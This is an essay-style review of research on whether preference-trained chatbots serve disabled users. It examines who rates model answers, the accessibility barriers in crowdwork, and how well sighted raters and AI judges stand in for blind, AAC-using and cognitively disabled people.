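# Disabled users as a test of whether preference-trained AI models serve minority needs

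## Preference training, disability and the argument to be tested

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini start out as language models that predict the next word of a text. Their developers then train them further, partly through preference training. People called raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and the developers adjust the model to give the kind of answer raters picked. What raters want from an answer may differ from what a later user needs. Disabled users are a demanding test of preference training because they may be unable to use the wrong kind of answer at all.

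Kodandaram, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Noise*, an interview study with 14 blind people, reproduce an example. A user asked ChatGPT how to share a document in Excel, said they were blind, and requested instructions that would work with a screen reader, the software that reads a screen aloud. ChatGPT's answer included the instruction to "click the green button". A sighted rater trying out those steps would find the button at a glance, and would probably prefer them to a longer list of keyboard shortcuts. The blind user had no way to tell which button it was. (The "probably" is a guess. Nobody put that pair of answers to raters, and a careful one might have noticed the word "blind" and marked the answer down.)

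The example also does not show whether preference training caused the fault, because Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed users and did not compare a model before and after that training. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which the model learns from huge amounts of existing text, could produce the same fault. Microsoft's help page on inserting a table in Word relies on annotated screenshots and phrases like "click Insert", and gives no keyboard equivalent. A model that learned from many such pages would write like them before any rater saw its answers. Few studies of disabled users can separate these two causes.

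### How preference training works

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established in 2022 with its InstructGPT model. Developers first train the model on example answers so that it replies to a question instead of just continuing the text, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next they have the model write two answers to a prompt and ask a rater which is better, and they repeat this over a great many prompts. They use the raters' choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and predicts, as a single number, how much raters would like that answer.

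The Bradley–Terry formula connects those numbers to the raters' choices:

P(A ≻ B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, and r(x, A) and r(x, B) are their rewards. P(A ≻ B | x) is the chance that a rater will choose A over B. The logistic function, σ, turns the difference between the rewards into a chance between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives A about a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten to every reward doesn't change the chances. To fit the reward model, developers minimize the average of −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) ) over all the recorded choices. The penalty is largest where the model scored the rejected answer much higher than the chosen one. The formula has no symbol for the rater, which matters when developers pool choices from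 people with different needs.

In the last stage the language model writes answers to more prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model is only a stand-in for what people want, and if developers push too hard on it the language model learns to produce answers that score well and are bad. They therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. What they maximize is

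average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, KL measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are, and β sets how much that distance costs.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut. As *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed, developers can pursue the same goal with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. For any given reward, it is possible to work out which model strikes the best balance between reward and penalty. Running that calculation backwards gives the reward that a given model implies:

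r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt

where y is an answer and π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives it. An answer has a high implied reward if training has made it more likely than it was at the start. When this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula, the prompt-only term cancels, because both answers share the prompt. What remains is a quantity that developers can compute directly from pairs of chosen and rejected answers. DPO needs less computing power than RLHF, which puts it within reach of small research groups. Gao, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Direct Preference Optimization*, used it to train text-simplification models on the choices of people with intellectual disabilities. But it starts from the same pairs and makes the same assumption about how people choose, so any worry about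 who the raters are applies to both methods.

According to Lambert, preference training mostly shapes style, along with preferences that are hard to put into rules. He compares two answers to a question about sleeping better. An early language model gave one plain sentence, while the modern answer has headings, a numbered list, bullet points and arrows. The screen-reader users Kodandaram and colleagues interviewed valued headings on web forums, because a keyboard command jumps from one to the next, but disliked stray symbols, which their software reads out one at a time. For such users, the formatted answer could be better or worse than the plain one, depending on whether the chat window turns the model's formatting marks into real headings. That depends on the interface's design, which raters don't control.

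AI models now make some of the choices too, alongside human raters. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs around a dollar or more, and an AI judgement less than a cent. Developers use AI judges widely, sometimes with a rubric, a written list of criteria for a particular prompt. The balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown. As a rule of thumb, Lambert considers AI preferences less noisy than human ones but more biased. A rubric could in principle help disabled users, if whoever writes it thinks to add a criterion such as "gives every step as a keystroke".

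### What counts as a disability

The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates in its fact sheet *Disability* (2023) that 1.3 billion people, or 16% of the world's population, have a significant disability. WHO treats disability as the result of an interaction between a health condition, such as blindness, dementia or a spinal cord injury, and a person's circumstances and surroundings. By this definition, a chatbot's answer is part of the surroundings, and a badly built answer adds to the disability. The 1.3 billion figure does not measure how many people chatbots serve badly, since many people with a spinal cord injury, for example, read text as easily as anyone else. Three groups matter most here because their disabilities directly affect reading or producing language.

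Many blind people, and some with low vision, use a screen reader. *What is a Screen Reader?*, a leaflet from the Texas School for the Blind and Visually Impaired, defines it as software that converts the text on a screen into speech or braille. Users navigate with keyboard commands or touch gestures. The common programs are JAWS, NVDA and VoiceOver, and they read out a page's contents in the order they appear in its code. *Adapting Online Customer Reviews for Blind Users* (2025) calls this one-dimensional reading. A sighted reader can skip a rambling introduction at a glance, but a screen-reader user often has to listen to it. In that study's interviews with 30 blind people, participants often grew tired after only a few restaurant reviews.

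Augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) covers the methods and devices used by people who cannot rely on speech, from gestures and letter boards to machines that speak typed or selected words. AAC is augmentative when it adds to a person's speech and alternative when it replaces it, according to *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC)*, a page by the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA). The page cites an estimate that 97 million people worldwide might benefit from AAC, including about 5 million Americans. Fewer Americans use AAC devices, though the number is more than 2 million according to ASHA's *Back-to-School* (2026). When a language model is built into an AAC device, its output reaches other people as the user's own words.

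Cognitive disabilities are conditions that affect memory, attention, learning or understanding, including intellectual disability and dementia. Gao and colleagues write that people with intellectual disabilities may find it hard to read texts with complex sentences, specialist vocabulary, unexplained metaphors, or too much information at once. They add that researchers seldom ask these readers what they prefer. Part of the reason is that a person who struggles with a complicated text may also struggle to explain what was wrong with it.

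### Needs, tastes and insults

An access need is something a person requires in order to use an answer at all, such as a blind person's need for the name of a button rather than its colour. A taste is a liking for one usable answer over another. A nervous speaker's choice between brisk advice and warm reassurance before a presentation is usually a matter of taste. A rough test is whether the person could still have finished the task with the answer they liked less. Some cases fall in between. One of the blind interviewees described answers that hid the steps in the middle of a long story, so that she had to listen, rewind and listen again. She could use such an answer, but it took her longer than it would take a sighted reader.

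Preference data barely capture this distinction. A rater who finds one answer slightly nicer and a rater who finds the other answer useless each contribute one choice. Some early projects also asked raters how strongly they preferred an answer. Lambert describes an eight-point scale for this, but the developers reduced the ratings to a win or loss before training the reward model.

Poor service is also different from offensive language, and the argument below is about service. Much of the earlier research on disability and language models looked for openly ableist text, meaning text that demeans disabled people. *AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025), a benchmark of answers to questions that mention a disability, describes a less obvious failure. Asked about help for a person with a visual impairment, a model treated the impairment as one of hearing and suggested hearing aids or sign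 language. Such an answer can be polite. A filter for insults would pass it, and so might a rater who knew little about either disability.

### The argument and its rival

The worry about preference training and disabled users comes down to six premises.

1. Ratings come mostly from people who do not have the need in question.
2. People without a need misjudge what serves those who have it.
3. Pooling the ratings, and then optimizing a model against the pooled result, favours the majority's choice.
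4. The resulting models serve disabled users worse than other users.
5. Stating the need to the model does not repair this.
6. Failure here is evidence that preference-trained models also fail other minorities.

The first three premises describe a cause, and they depend on one another. If raters without a disability judged well on behalf of disabled people, the shortage of disabled raters would hardly matter. If developers kept the choices of different groups separate, even a few disabled raters might be enough. Worse service, by contrast, could have causes unrelated to raters, such as a web full of screenshots. In that case it would be a fair complaint about AI models but not evidence against preference training. The step to other minorities is the most open to challenge. Disability is a hard case, so a minority whose wishes are closer to those of typical raters could be served well even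 where blind users are served badly.

How much it matters who the raters are also depends on what their ratings are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. In the first, raters extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to review. The absence of disabled raters is then not a fault in itself, and a company that wants keyboard steps for blind users can put that in the instructions. In the second, raters provide evidence about some fact, such as which answer is more helpful, and people who don't have a particular need are poor judges of what meets it. In the third, raters have a kind of authority as a representative sample of the public, so leaving disabled people out is wrong even when everyone else correctly guesses what they need. Coyne adds that when a minority of raters has very different preferences from the majority,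 both the evidence view and the authority view may call for giving the minority's ratings extra weight.

Opponents accept much of this but deny that it matters. They argue that preference training sets a model's default style, which users can easily change. On this view, a capable model that follows instructions can meet any need the user tells it about, so a blind user who asks for keystrokes should get them, whoever the raters were. *Lost in Instructions* (2026), a study of blind people working with product manuals, gives this some support. In it, ChatGPT described one part to assemble as a rectangular panel with an oval cut-out for a handle. A person can check that description by touch, so models can evidently write for someone who cannot see. ChatGPT also has a memory feature and custom instructions, so in principle a user has to state a requirement only once.

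The same study found that AI tools tended to fall back on visual directions, and the Excel user was still directed to the green button after stating the need. Five participants told Kodandaram and colleagues that a chatbot ignored a plain request for step-by-step instructions, and seven said they were tired of describing their set-up again in every new conversation. Participants often found the memory and customization features hard to configure. These reports come from a small group and concern models that have since been replaced, and newer models may follow instructions better. But the opposing view also relies on users to say what they need, and better models would not change that. A blind computer user with years of practice can ask for shortcuts by name, while a person with an intellectual disability may not know which change to a text would help, or how to ask for it.

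## Who rates the answers that models are trained on

The first premise is that ratings come mostly from people who do not have the need in question. This would be true even if the raters matched the world's population exactly. The WHO estimates that 84% of people have no significant disability, and any single need, such as the need for keyboard steps, is much rarer than disability as a whole. The premise is therefore easy to accept, but little follows from it alone. More depends on how many raters, if any, have the need and what the developers want their raters for.

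### What developers publish about raters

Raters are typically crowdworkers, people who do short online jobs for small payments, according to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Little is recorded about who they are. In *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a proposal for documenting such work, Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues complain that dataset builders treat crowdworkers as interchangeable, choose them on measures of quality, and record little about how their backgrounds shape their judgements.

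Google asked about disability when it built LaMDA, a chatbot model it described in 2022. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) report the answers for two groups in *LaMDA*. The first group, Google employees and a few crowdworkers, chatted with the model to produce conversations for others to judge. Of those who answered an optional survey, 12% reported a disability. The second group, the raters, were 116 American crowdworkers who judged whether the model's replies were safe. Of these, 15% reported a disability and 7% preferred not to say.

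That 15% is close to the WHO's 16% but well below the 26% estimate for American adults cited in *Understanding the Microtask Crowdsourcing Experience for Workers with Disabilities* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), though the definitions may differ. The bigger problem is that the 15% combines cognitive, hearing, medical, mental health, motor and vision conditions, and a rater with depression may read a chatbot's answer just as anyone else would. Only 2% of raters, about two people, reported a vision disability. Three raters judged each reply, so if everyone did an equal share of the work, at least one of those two judged about one reply in twenty.

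Google used these ratings to build a filter that removes unsafe replies, which is a narrower use than preference training. Thoppilan and colleagues give no breakdown of the crowdworkers who rated whether replies were sensible, specific and interesting, which is closer to what raters judge in preference training. And a rater pool from 2022 can't represent the pools used for current chatbots.

Newer research projects often collect other details. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) recorded the gender, age, ethnicity and political orientation of 1,095 raters but lists nothing on disability. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) recruited half of its 104 raters for their lived experience of immigration, religion, or gender and sexuality, but not of disability. Seven of the 52 people recruited as lacking such experience later reported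 having it, so recruitment categories can miss people. *AUTALIC* (2024), a dataset of language hostile to autistic people, comes closer to covering disability, since at least three of its nine annotators identified as neurodivergent.

Ratings may come from users as well as crowdworkers. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and *Ethics and Persuasion* presumes that OpenAI trains on the replies. Some of those users must be disabled, but it is unknown how many disabled users answer. A user who has to listen to both answers in full has more reason than most to skip the question.

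### What keeps disabled people out of rating work

Disabled people do take part in crowdwork, some of them because of a disability. Díaz and colleagues note that health problems leave many crowdworkers able to work only from home. Rechkemmer and Yin surveyed 1,097 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large marketplace for such jobs, and 181 (16.5%) reported a disability. The most common type was depression, "bad nerves" or anxiety, reported by 83 people. Twenty-five people, about 2% of the whole sample, had difficulty seeing even with glasses or contact lenses, which is similar to the share in LaMDA's safety pool. But the survey could only reach people who had managed to join and use the platform.

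Screen-reader users face obstacles from the first page. In *The Crowd Work Accessibility Problem*, Swaminathan, Hara and Bigham (2017) ran an automatic checker on the opening pages of 100 Mechanical Turk survey tasks, using the most basic level of the international web accessibility guidelines. Only two tasks passed. In 93, the code did not connect labels to the things they labelled, so a screen reader would present a set of buttons without a name even if the word "Gender" appeared beside them. In 56, a form had no submit button, which can block anyone who relies on a keyboard instead of a mouse. The researchers also checked 12 transcription tasks by hand and found one that gave all its instructions in a picture with no text description.

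An automatic check does not prove that a determined worker would have failed, and the study is nine years old. Companies whose raters use in-house software may do better or worse than Mechanical Turk did.

Time limits are another barrier. In Rechkemmer and Yin's survey, 40% of disabled workers had trouble finishing tasks in the allotted time more often than "sometimes". On average, disabled workers reported this trouble more often than other workers did, by 0.62 standard deviations, a fairly large gap. One man with a neuromuscular disease said he usually took twice as long as the estimates because he couldn't click fast enough. Workers who run out of time lose the pay, and those whose answers the client rejects also lose standing, which closes off later jobs. *Accessible Crowdwork*, which included a survey of 631 disabled adults, had already found that the design of tasks can shut disabled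 people out and damage their reputations as workers. *Investigating the accessibility of crowdwork tasks on Mechanical Turk* (Uzor, Jacques and colleagues, 2021) also found that the completion times and presentation of tasks often didn't suit disabled workers' needs.

A sighted rater can glance between two answers shown side by side, but a screen reader speaks them in sequence, so a blind rater has to remember the first while listening to the second, or go back and search for the relevant passage. This is an inference from how screen readers work, as Swaminathan and colleagues did not test screens of this kind. Side-by-side text may also be hard for people with memory or reading difficulties, and researchers have built a separate rating tool for people with intellectual disabilities. Comparisons do not require this layout. In the survey behind *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist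 Language with AI* (2026), 106 disabled people reviewed one annotator's work at a time before saying which they preferred.

Disabled workers told Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2024), in a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, that digital hiring assessments had many accessibility barriers. The online tests that decide who becomes a rater may well have the same ones. A test can also exclude people through the answers it rewards. Coyne reports that OpenAI, when choosing raters for InstructGPT, tended to turn away candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. A blind candidate who gave a low rating to an answer that said "click the green button" would lose points on such a test if the researchers hadn't thought about screen readers. Something similar happens in ordinary crowdwork. A worker with depression and post-traumatic stress disorder told Rechkemmer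 and Yin about rejected jobs: "my answers were not mainstream and so they rejected me".

Developers have good reasons to screen raters. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many recorded choices do not express any real preference, because people make up an answer on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from their data, the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Such screening changes what a model learns, for better or worse. Checking whether raters agree with themselves seems fairer than checking whether they agree with the designers, since a blind rater with a stable need would pass, although a rater whose concentration varies with illness might not. Some developers screen much less. According to Coyne, Anthropic's researchers in 2022 chose raters for the sophistication and variety of their conversations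 and did not filter them on agreement.

Disabled people are also left out of rating partly through habit. *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation* (2026) says developers collect data from disabled people but leave them out of the labelling, and *NaviNote* (2026) similarly says most crowdsourcing tools treat blind people as the ones asking for help. Yet researchers who look for disabled raters can find them. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024), 170 disabled people, 55 of whom were blind or had low vision, labelled ableist language or judged an AI model's attempts to do so. The 106 people in the later survey included 31 with a vision impairment and 20 with an intellectual or learning disability. These projects concerned insults and stereotypes, so they don't show which everyday answers such raters would pick.

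### What the absence of disabled raters would mean

Coyne distinguishes two ideals for a pool of raters. A pool is diverse if it contains a wide range of relevant differences, and representative if it roughly matches the population's make-up. Including twenty screen-reader users in a pool of a hundred would make the pool more diverse but less representative. The share of disabled people in LaMDA's safety pool roughly matched the worldwide share, but the pool had little diversity in vision. Which ideal matters depends on which of Coyne's three roles the raters play.

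If raters extend the designers' judgement, neither ideal matters much. InstructGPT is Coyne's main example, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. A blind rater in that role would have to guess what the designers wanted, and the designers could overrule the guess. Disabled people's knowledge would have to enter through the written instructions or the principles that an AI judge applies. Coyne mentions a variant in which a representative outside group writes those principles.

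If raters supply evidence, their diversity matters most on questions of fact, such as whether a set of instructions works with a screen reader. A proportional share of screen-reader users could still be too few. Developers could even reserve such questions for those users, since Coyne allows for excluding raters who lack the relevant expertise.

If the evidence is instead meant to show what the public as a whole prefers, a representative pool is the natural choice, but leaving out a small group barely changes the estimate. If the missing group makes up 2% of the public, its absence can shift the share who prefer a given answer by at most two percentage points. Such a poll could be very accurate and still fail to show that the popular answer is useless to blind people.

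If raters hold authority, they resemble a small legislature whose legitimacy comes from representing the public. Leaving disabled people out weakens that legitimacy, but volunteers from a crowdwork site have little to begin with because they are not a random sample of the public.

Factual evidence seems to fit access needs best, because whether a user can find a button doesn't depend on how many people think they can. Authority makes more sense for questions such as how a chatbot should talk about disability, where disabled people may disagree and there may be no fact to discover.

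### Whether the raters' make-up changes the model

The choice of raters would matter less in practice if models turned out much the same whoever rated the answers. Ali and colleagues tested this for gender, politics and ethnicity. Each of their American and German raters scored five answers to gender-related prompts on five-point scales, for qualities that included toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters, with equal amounts of data from the two groups in each pair. They repeated the training with seven models and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, score the results. They also varied how they recorded and combined the ratings.

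| Comparison | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings vs men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings vs conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White raters' vs Black raters' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Keeping every rating vs majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |
| Five-point scale vs two-point scale | Toxicity | −0.044 |

So the raters' make-up did change the models. The differences between groups were about 3 to 5 percentage points and consistent across the seven models. But how disagreement was handled affected toxicity more than twice as much as the raters' gender did. Even people within the same group disagreed a good deal. Their agreement on toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

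Conservative and Black raters scored the same answers as more emotionally aware than liberal and White raters did, yet GPT-4o-mini gave lower emotional-awareness scores to the models trained on conservative and Black raters' ratings. Perhaps GPT-4o-mini's idea of emotional awareness is closer to that of liberal and White raters. The researchers found 85% agreement between its scores and those of human experts, which suggests that its scores are reliable but doesn't show whose standard they reflect. A lower score therefore doesn't mean that a model served Black users worse. A test of blind raters' influence would have the same problem if a judge with no experience of screen readers scored the answers.

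Other evidence suggests smaller differences between groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the preferable action in short scenarios, and their average leaning towards a given trait was stable across all recorded demographic groups. However, these averages can hide disagreement about particular scenarios, and general behavioural traits are quite different from whether a reader can use an answer.

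It is hard to say how much including disabled raters would change a model. Ali and colleagues replaced one group's ratings entirely with another's, a far bigger change than adding a few blind raters to a large pool. Whether even a proportional share would alter the trained model depends on how developers combine the ratings. But their groups disagreed about tone, and only by degrees. An instruction to click the green button fails nearly everyone who cannot see the screen, so blind raters might agree with one another much more than those groups did, and their ratings could have a larger effect on prompts where sight matters.

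## Whether people without a disability can judge for those who have one

The shortage of disabled raters matters much less if other raters can judge well on their behalf. The second premise is that they can't. When someone without a need judges what would serve a person who has it, they are making a proxy judgement. An ordinary rater has to imagine the other person's situation. An accessibility expert, such as a professional who writes audio descriptions of films for blind audiences, can also draw on training and written guidelines. An AI judge can use only what its training data and prompt contain about disabled people, which may be a lot or very little. Almost any expert would notice the problem with an instruction like "Click the green button", which relies on seeing colour. Whether an ordinary rater or an AI judge would object to it probably depends on their instructions.

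Researchers and developers use proxies partly because they are cheap and easy to find. Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022), in *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, paid sighted crowdworkers $6.15 each to rate image descriptions, and most finished within half an hour. Blind and low-vision participants received $75 each, and most needed between an hour and a half and two and a half hours. (They also had written questions to answer, so the gap overstates the difference in rating speed.)

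Disabled people often disagree with one another, too. Nobody can expect a proxy to match their judgements more closely than they match each other's.

### What sighted raters get right about image descriptions

Web pages can include written descriptions of images, which screen readers read aloud. Kreiss and colleagues had crowdworkers write these descriptions for images in Wikipedia articles. They put each image in three different articles because the right description depends on the article. A photograph of a park could illustrate an article on gazebos or one on sculpture, and a description that mentions only the gazebo doesn't help someone reading about sculpture. Then 59 sighted people and 16 people who were blind or had low vision rated, on five-point scales, each description's overall quality, how well it helped them imagine the image, how relevant its details were, how much irrelevant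 detail it contained, and how well the image fitted the article.

Both groups rated 68 of the descriptions. Kreiss and colleagues report that the correlation between the groups' average ratings was about 0.5 for overall quality and above 0.6 for relevance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. If the averages follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.5 means that the two groups would favour the same description in about two-thirds of randomly chosen pairs, compared with half by chance.

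The underlying agreement is probably closer than that. Only four blind or low-vision people rated each description, so each average depends heavily on who those four were, and this sort of noise lowers a correlation. The standard correction is

true correlation = observed correlation / √(R₁ × R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two groups' averages, meaning the share of the variation that reflects real differences between descriptions and not the luck of who rated them. If both were 0.7 (a value made up for illustration), the true correlation would be about 0.71, and the groups would favour the same description in three pairs out of four.

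Sighted participants rated each description twice, first without the image, as a blind reader would have to, and then with it. Seeing the image barely changed how well their ratings matched those of blind and low-vision people, except on whether the image fitted the article, where the correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.67. So hiding the image from sighted raters does not make them judge as blind people do.

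Blind and low-vision people tended to give longer descriptions higher overall ratings, and length alone accounted for about 15% of the variation. Sighted people's overall ratings had no significant relation to length. Both groups found more irrelevant detail in longer descriptions, but the tendency was stronger among sighted people. Kreiss and colleagues suspect the influence of popular guidelines that recommend brevity. Whatever its cause, a consistent difference like this matters more for preference training than random mistakes do. Random mistakes cancel out as developers add raters, but if sighted raters consistently undervalue detail, adding more of them only increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer.

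Blind people don't always want longer answers. In *How Blind and Low-Vision Individuals Prefer Large Vision-Language Model-Generated Scene Descriptions*, An, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied AI descriptions meant to help people find their way through streets and buildings. All six participants in the first round said that concise descriptions worked well, which makes sense for someone listening while walking. But they disagreed about what a description could leave out. Pairs of participants who rated the same descriptions agreed between 22% and 41% of the time. Two who remembered seeing liked to hear about colours, which others considered irrelevant. One wanted distances in steps and another in metres. There is therefore no single right answer for a sighted rater trying to guess what blind users want.

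Some of the blind and low-vision participants' objections would be hard for a sighted person to predict. An and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, revise descriptions by even smaller models, expecting it to improve them. Most participants preferred the unrevised versions, perhaps because GPT-4o mini tended to add warnings to watch out for cars or pedestrians. People who have walked with a white cane for decades don't need such warnings, but a sighted rater might well have rewarded them as considerate. The project's 24 sighted reviewers had also approved a list of questions that a blind person might ask such a system. The participants found most of them plausible but thought a few unlikely, including "I want to cross the street."

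### Automatic scores

Researchers had programs that scored descriptions automatically long before developers used chatbots as judges. Like a reward model, such a program can steer a language model towards whatever it measures.

Kreiss and colleagues tested two automatic metrics for image descriptions. CLIPScore measures how closely a description matches its image. It gave real descriptions higher average scores than randomly swapped ones (0.73 versus 0.43), but among the real ones its scores had no significant relation to the ratings given by either blind and low-vision people or sighted people. SPURTS, which measures only the style of the text, had a correlation of 0.41 with blind and low-vision people's overall ratings, mostly because both rose with length. When the researchers adapted CLIPScore to take the surrounding article into account, its correlation with overall ratings rose more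 for sighted people who had seen the image (from 0.14 to 0.33) than for blind and low-vision people (from 0.08 to 0.20).

An and colleagues found an even weaker relation, measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. One widely used metric, PAC-S, reached 0.56 on a standard collection of sighted people's judgements, but only between −0.01 and 0.05 on the blind and low-vision participants' ratings. The best existing metric reached 0.10 on participants' overall ratings. The researchers built their own metric using what participants had told them, but it improved on that figure by only 0.002.

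Some of this gap has causes other than blindness. The sighted people judged different texts, mostly short captions, whereas the blind and low-vision participants rated replies to requests for directions. Only 98 descriptions were rated, and most had overall scores close to 4 out of 5, so there was little difference between them for a metric to predict. The participants also disagreed so much that no metric could have tracked their average opinion well. Ratings of the same descriptions by sighted people would have shown how much of the gap was due to sight.

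The same research group later built a larger dataset and trained an AI judge on it. Kim, An and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?*, had 25 sighted people rate the descriptions because recruiting enough blind people was impractical. They accepted that sighted people could not say whether a description would make a blind person less afraid, so they replaced that question with ones anyone can check against a photograph, such as whether the description mentions hazards and whether it invents things that aren't there. Sighted raters are sensible proxies for such questions, but they also judged whether each description was sufficient and concise, the qualities that the blind and low-vision participants had disagreed about. GPT-4o mini then scored about 1,570 training examples for the AI judge, which added another proxy between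 blind users and the final scores.

### Recognizing ableist language

Research on ableist language includes a rare case in which disabled people, non-disabled people and AI models all rated the same texts. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled Americans rated comments from a set of 200, of which the researchers had classed 175 as ableist. Four language models from 2024 also rated the comments, and the scales ran up to 10.

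| Rater | Toxicity of ableist comments | Ableism of ableist comments | Ableism of other comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 | 2.23 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 | 2.25 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 | 2.61 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 | 1.78 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 | 3.62 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 | 3.21 |

Non-disabled people rated the ableist comments about a point less harmful than disabled people did, but they easily distinguished them from the other comments. A gap in average ratings may do less damage to preference training than it seems to, because raters there choose between two answers. Someone who scores every answer a point too low but ranks them correctly still makes the right choices. The same caution applies to *Generating Contextually-Relevant Navigation Instructions for Blind and Low Vision People* (2024), a small study in which blind and low-vision participants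 rated instructions as less useful than sighted participants did.

A model's average toxicity score can be further from disabled people's even when it ranks comments more as they do. Gemini's scores for ableist comments were the furthest below disabled people's on average, but they put the comments in the most similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.51. GPT-4's average was closer, but its rank correlation was only 0.36. Gemini would probably have served disabled people better if the task were to compare two comments.

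The models erred most often on remarks that sound kind. Disabled people rated "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 for toxicity, while GPT-4 rated it 3.80. Claude and Llama also made the opposite mistake, giving scores of 6 or more for ableism to a comment explaining that a word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Disabled people gave that comment 1.33. A model trained on such judgements could learn to patronize disabled users and to avoid frank discussion of ableism. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, though, since only the human raters received definitions of toxicity and ableism.

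Another 40 disabled people reviewed the models' explanations of why comments were ableist. They liked that some were brief, but often found the explanations generic, clinical or judgemental. One described them as "condemnation with no explanation".

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* is more favourable to AI judges. Disabled people with some training in disability or diversity issues and GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, each marked subtly ableist phrases in short stories, explained the problem and suggested corrections. When 106 other disabled people reviewed the results, they agreed with the human annotators and with GPT-4o at about the same rate, 72%. Asked which annotator they preferred overall, 44% chose GPT-4o, 23% chose the human and the rest had no preference. Reviewers liked GPT-4o's clarity and consistency, though some called its tone sterile.

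However, the "human annotator" was several people, whose comments on each story the researchers merged by hand-editing summaries that GPT-4o had drafted. Some reviewers complained that the human corrections contradicted the explanations, as one might expect from merged work. So the result doesn't show that GPT-4o would beat a single disabled editor. The human version scored slightly higher for identifying ableist phrases in six of the seven disability groups, and GPT-4o for correcting them in six. GPT-4o's advantage seems to have been more in writing than in identifying ableism.

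The disabled annotators agreed only modestly with one another about which sentences were ableist. Kappa ranged from 0.18 among people with reduced mobility to 0.40 among people with intellectual or learning disabilities. With agreement that low, some of a proxy's apparent errors are differences of opinion that also exist among disabled people.

### Descriptions written to expert guidelines

The strongest evidence in favour of proxies comes from research on video descriptions. In *VideoA11y*, Li, Padmanabhuni and colleagues (2025) collected 154 guidelines for professional describers from four sources, including Netflix and the British regulator Ofcom, and reduced them to 42 that a model could follow. They gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, these guidelines and frames from each video, and had it improve a description written by an untrained person. Forty blind or low-vision people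 then compared the original and improved descriptions without knowing who or what had written them. They chose GPT-4V's version in 180 of 200 comparisons, and rated its clarity 8.4 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.3 for the original.

Sighted crowdworkers also rated the guideline-based descriptions higher than those written by untrained people on every measure. A developer who relied on sighted raters alone would therefore have favored the same descriptions as blind viewers. When one answer is much better than another, people without a disability may be able to judge well enough for those who have it.

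However, the original descriptions were easy to improve on. They came from general video datasets and averaged 20 words, compared with 52 for the new ones, so some of the preference may have been for more detail. Blind and low-vision viewers also never saw what GPT-4V wrote without the guidelines. Sighted raters found those versions more descriptive than the untrained people's but otherwise no better, which suggests that much of the improvement came from the guidelines. When Li and colleagues compared GPT-4V with four accessibility researchers who followed the same guidelines, only sighted crowdworkers and seven professional describers judged the results. The professionals preferred GPT-4V's description for 33 of 47 videos, but it is unknown whether blind viewers would have agreed.

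A sighted proxy is a better judge of a description's accuracy than a blind or low-vision viewer. The blind and low-vision viewers rated GPT-4V's descriptions 8.1 for accuracy and the originals 5.6, but six of the 40 were completely blind and the rest had very limited sight. Many could have checked a description only against the soundtrack and their sense of what was plausible. *CANVAS* (Nagarajan, 2026) cites earlier research showing that blind people tend to trust fluent captions and fill in missing details themselves.

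Existing guidelines for describing online video don't allow for how blind and low-vision people's needs vary with what they are watching and why, according to *It's Kind of Context Dependent* (2024). Jiang, Jung and colleagues surveyed 85 blind or low-vision people and interviewed 15 of them. Participants wanted details of actions and equipment in a how-to video, but cared more about clothing and settings in short videos they watched to keep up with friends.

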